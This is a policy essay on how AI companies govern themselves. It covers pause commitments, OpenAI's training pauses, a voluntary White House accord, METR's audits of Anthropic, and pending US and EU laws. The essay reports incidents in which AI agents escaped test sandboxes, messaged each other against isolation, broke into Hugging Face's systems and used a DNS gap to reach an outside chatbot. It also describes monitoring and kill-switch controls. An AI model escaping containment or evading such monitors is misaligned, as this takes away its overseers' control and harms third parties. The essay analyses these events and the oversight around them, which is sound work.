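The most important reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Suppose a company's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a rival's add 3, for a total of 4. If the company pauses, its customers go to the rival, which grows faster and takes more risks. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if the rival's contribution rises above 4, so a rise to 3.5 would still leave the world safer than before.

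Nobody knows how to measure that number, and a company with billions of dollars at stake is a poor judge of it. The experiments on litigants suggest that even honest executives would lean towards the estimate that lets them continue. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the clearest veto the policy gives the trust, and it applies where the executives' judgement is most likely to be biased. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role was "major", and the chief executive and the officer see the report first.

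Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. It also says it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. But it has no obligation to stop if rivals are close behind and careless, and it considers such a situation likely enough to prepare for.

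Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people now regarded AI companies' safety commitments as worthless. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had weakened its commitments because of competitive pressure. Thezvi considered that account oversimplified but not wrong.

Anthropic can fairly reply that it always described the policy as one that would change, and that it explained this change in detail. But competition was already the obvious threat to such a promise in 2023. Anthropic made the promise when the dangerous thresholds were far away and keeping it required little sacrifice, then withdrew it as they came closer and the sacrifice grew. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one board member defended the change as a way to avoid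 "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which Ulysses had done because he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had retained its promise to stop at the Critical threshold, and six months later it had to act on it. The trouble began with a different model. In May 2026 OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff investigators linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and restarted the evaluations three days later.

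The agents then found another way onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and it had not been running its monitors that read models' reasoning on those evaluations. As with the shuttle's foam, the people doing the work decided for themselves whether a strange event was a reason to stop. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs.

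On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason besides Hugging Face, that a coming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

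A written limit therefore seems to have had some effect on a company under intense commercial pressure. But the framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level, and it hadn't. It restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model was Critical. The company was working out what would satisfy its own limit at the worst time, while it was waiting to continue.

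Anthropic did not pause that August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that would make a pause necessary, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Anthropic's models had also got into other organisations' systems after someone accidentally left them without a sandbox, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident more serious. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

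The second pause followed a much smaller incident. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help. A monitor noticed within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, while it found the cause and added two independent blocks. This was a more cautious response than in May, when staff saw agents communicating and carried on.

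### New rules from the same company

OpenAI set out its revised approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to the public. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that training takes place without an internet connection and that monitors cover all internal use of models with tools. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the training job.

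A central system called Control Room can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if the researchers didn't build an off switch into their own programs. If Control Room itself fails, the output stops as well. This separates the researchers, who want their experiments to finish, from the people who can halt them. But someone has to give the order first, and in June the staff who could have asked for a halt advised against one. The automatic stop deals with that problem, at least for the breaches it can detect.

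The rules do less to stop the company's leaders from setting their own limits. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, and the foundation's committee oversees them. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, but the advisory group, whose members are company leaders, settles disagreements about whether to publish. OpenAI has also said that it should have to document the safety of every major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case, a structured argument of the kind that the nuclear and aviation industries use, "an aspirational north star". OpenAI will judge its own safety cases until someone else decides what counts as good enough.

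The pauses do show that an AI company can restrain itself for a few weeks, at some sacrifice, after a scare. They are weak evidence that it could do so for longer, because OpenAI announced both as its own decisions and chose when to restart. It would be a harder test if the chief executive wanted to release a model, the committee refused, and the model stayed unreleased for months while a rival took the company's customers. The two delays that Kolter described might have been smaller examples of this, but OpenAI has not released enough detail to tell.

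OpenAI doesn't claim it could pass such a test alone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading companies, together with government measures that change their incentives. OpenAI later proposed shared limits on how far new models may exceed human abilities, with safeguards that every developer would have to demonstrate before going further. It reasoned that a company that holds back by itself can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for withdrawing its promise to pause.

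## Who checks AI companies from outside?

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. In September, they got a voluntary agreement instead.

### What six companies promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* explains that "Super Intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

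Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the signed text, which describes four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, and ensure that the models don't hack other systems. An internal team must confirm that these controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" must also assess whether they do. An independent board committee must receive reports from all of them and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

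The text gave no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met a government task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene the board committee.

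The commitment has no legal force. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The commitment also sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings a year later. It has no rule on who chooses and pays the auditor, so by default the company will do both, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

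Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the agreement doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. But the gap is real, because a firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them without breaking the agreement.

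A company could also shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose its controls are inadequate, and each auditor independently has a 20% chance of passing them anyway. If the company gets a preliminary opinion from three auditors and hires the most favourable, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

Even a strict auditor might not achieve much, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company that intends to monitor 5% of its agents' work can pass the audit by doing so. The commitment therefore adds checkers, but each company still writes its own limits, grants its own waivers and decides whether to stop.

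Supporters see the commitment as a beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Meta and Nvidia also joined, although their chief executives had publicly opposed an earlier plan for a regulator. Even a weak promise from a reluctant company may be worth something if the company's own safety staff can cite it.

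### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic gives a better idea of what an outside evaluator can find out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In it, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do great harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from what remains. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

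In October, METR published its own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

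METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But METR thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This reason is uncomfortable because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", partly because they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence of safety if the tests would miss more misaligned models. Suppose someone initially gives a model a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and the model then passes every test. Assume the tests never raise a false alarm. If they would catch 95% of misaligned models, the chance falls to 0.005/0.905, or about 0.6%. If they would catch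 only half, it falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, and they had no way to discover this.

METR's access improved on 15 October, when six of its staff became able to use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. They also had company computers and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

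METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. In a later review published in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR was checking a limit that Anthropic could change, and Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report.

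METR now had access to more evidence but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is respectable, because publishing methods for faster AI research would make the race between developers worse. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

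Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only powers that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

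The October review is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the companies it checks, since METR criticised a company that could have suppressed the criticism. It doesn't show what would happen if METR found something that Anthropic badly wanted to hide. Gyges is right about power, though, since METR can check but cannot write a limit, refuse a waiver or stop a model.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify. More independence would not solve this problem. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could re-measure a factory's waste water and get a number, but METR has to weigh an argument. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of their evidence, so that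 researchers can work out what a good standard would be. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes one step in that direction, a pilot that examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same way.

### A standards body without a government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that could write such standards. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

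The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. Certification could fill a large gap in the White House commitment. But Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority's founders have not decided whether it would test models itself, and that nobody has specified its enforcement powers.

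The new body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokers regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and these penalties matter because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The AI companies at first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the administration. Without a law requiring membership, a company expelled from the new body could keep selling its models.

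The AI safety organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may have trouble staying separate from the companies. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists possible scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people understand the subject, but Barnes could end up advising the body that decides whether METR is qualified. Some people also worry that the founders will write standards that keep out competitors, especially developers who release their models openly.

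Meta's Oversight Board, an industry body that the company funds generously, can overrule Meta on single posts but can't stop it from changing the rules for all of them. Facebook, as Meta was then called, set up the board to review decisions about which posts to remove, and paid for it through a trust so that the company could not simply cut its budget. The trust protected the board's independence in single cases, and Meta has to follow its ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. But Meta writes the rules for posts, and the board can only recommend changes to them. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme. The board later criticised it for acting hastily.

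### Laws that could stop a model

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the proposals is law, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, already has comparable powers. The table compares these designs with the two voluntary ones.

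| Design | Who writes the limits | Who can waive them | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitment | Each company | Each company | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | Each company |
| Planned standards body | The body | Undecided | Auditors it certifies, and perhaps the body itself | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | The government, by not blocking | The government | The government |
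| MONITOR Act | The government, through what it approves | The government | The government | The government, simply by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | The government, including limits on how fast abilities grow | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | The government |
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers | The Commission, in part | The Commission | The Commission, within the EU |

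Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model without first setting binding rules for what makes one acceptable. Officials could act quickly against an unforeseen danger, but it would be hard for a company to predict what officials would object to.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator that was unsure about a model could then hold it back until there was proof of safety, as a cautious credit office does with large orders. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, it would let most models through when it lacked the evidence.

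But a check before release comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when no release was being considered. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would address this by placing government evaluators inside the companies. Unlike METR's staff, they would not need the company's invitation. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. A company could still take a risk if it decided the risk was worth the potential liability, but it would have a reason to look for dangers that the evaluators miss.

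None of the three would override stronger state laws. Anthropic drafted a bill, later leaked, that was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing nothing. Companies know things that lawmakers need to hear, but a company that drafts the law helps set its own limits.

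Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). EU lawmakers wrote the basic duties, and the Commission enforces them. The Commission can also grant something like a waiver. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides.

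Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after agents from both companies had escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can restrict a model once it is on sale but can do little before then, when its developers may understand it least.

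### Slow, ignorant, captured or too strong

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and companies may replace their best models several times in that period. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Much of the delay comes from writing detailed standards. A government could take the power to stop a model first and write the standards later, but this would give officials more discretion in the meantime.

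Trump gave the case against outside inspectors when he told reporters that it was hard for somebody to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That is true, but insiders miss things too. Fortune reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Anthropic's withheld examples also suggest that outsiders could learn much of what they don't know if they had access, which a law can require. Expertise costs more to provide, and according to 李, some of those planning the industry body doubt that the Commerce Department's existing centre for testing AI models has the resources that testing frontier models will require.

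Evaluators who work inside a company for years may start to think like its staff. In 2009 a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its bank supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks. A government can reduce this risk by rotating evaluators between companies, paying them from public funds and limiting their right to take jobs with the companies afterwards. METR and Anthropic could also agree to all of these measures, but only a law could stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

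The Commerce Department is an awkward place for a strict regulator because one of its main jobs is to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power before Congress split it. Putting the regulator in an existing department would save time and give it access to the testing centre's staff, but the regulator's head would report to a secretary who also wants American AI companies to win customers abroad.

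A regulator with the power to stop a release could also abuse that power. A president could delay the models of a company that had criticised him, or approve them in return for a favour, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* he could probably fire a regulator who refused to help. In one respect, the MONITOR Act carries more of this risk than the FRONTIER Act, because it would let officials delay a model by doing nothing. Deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal to a court would make abuse harder. So would keeping the evaluators separate from the official who decides, since that official would then have to overrule a written finding to abuse the power.

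Leaving AI companies to regulate themselves does not keep the state out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the September agreement as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Yet an intelligence chief whom the president can dismiss at will chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. The agreement has no statute behind it, so if the task force pressured a company improperly, the company could not show a judge any written limit on the task force's powers.
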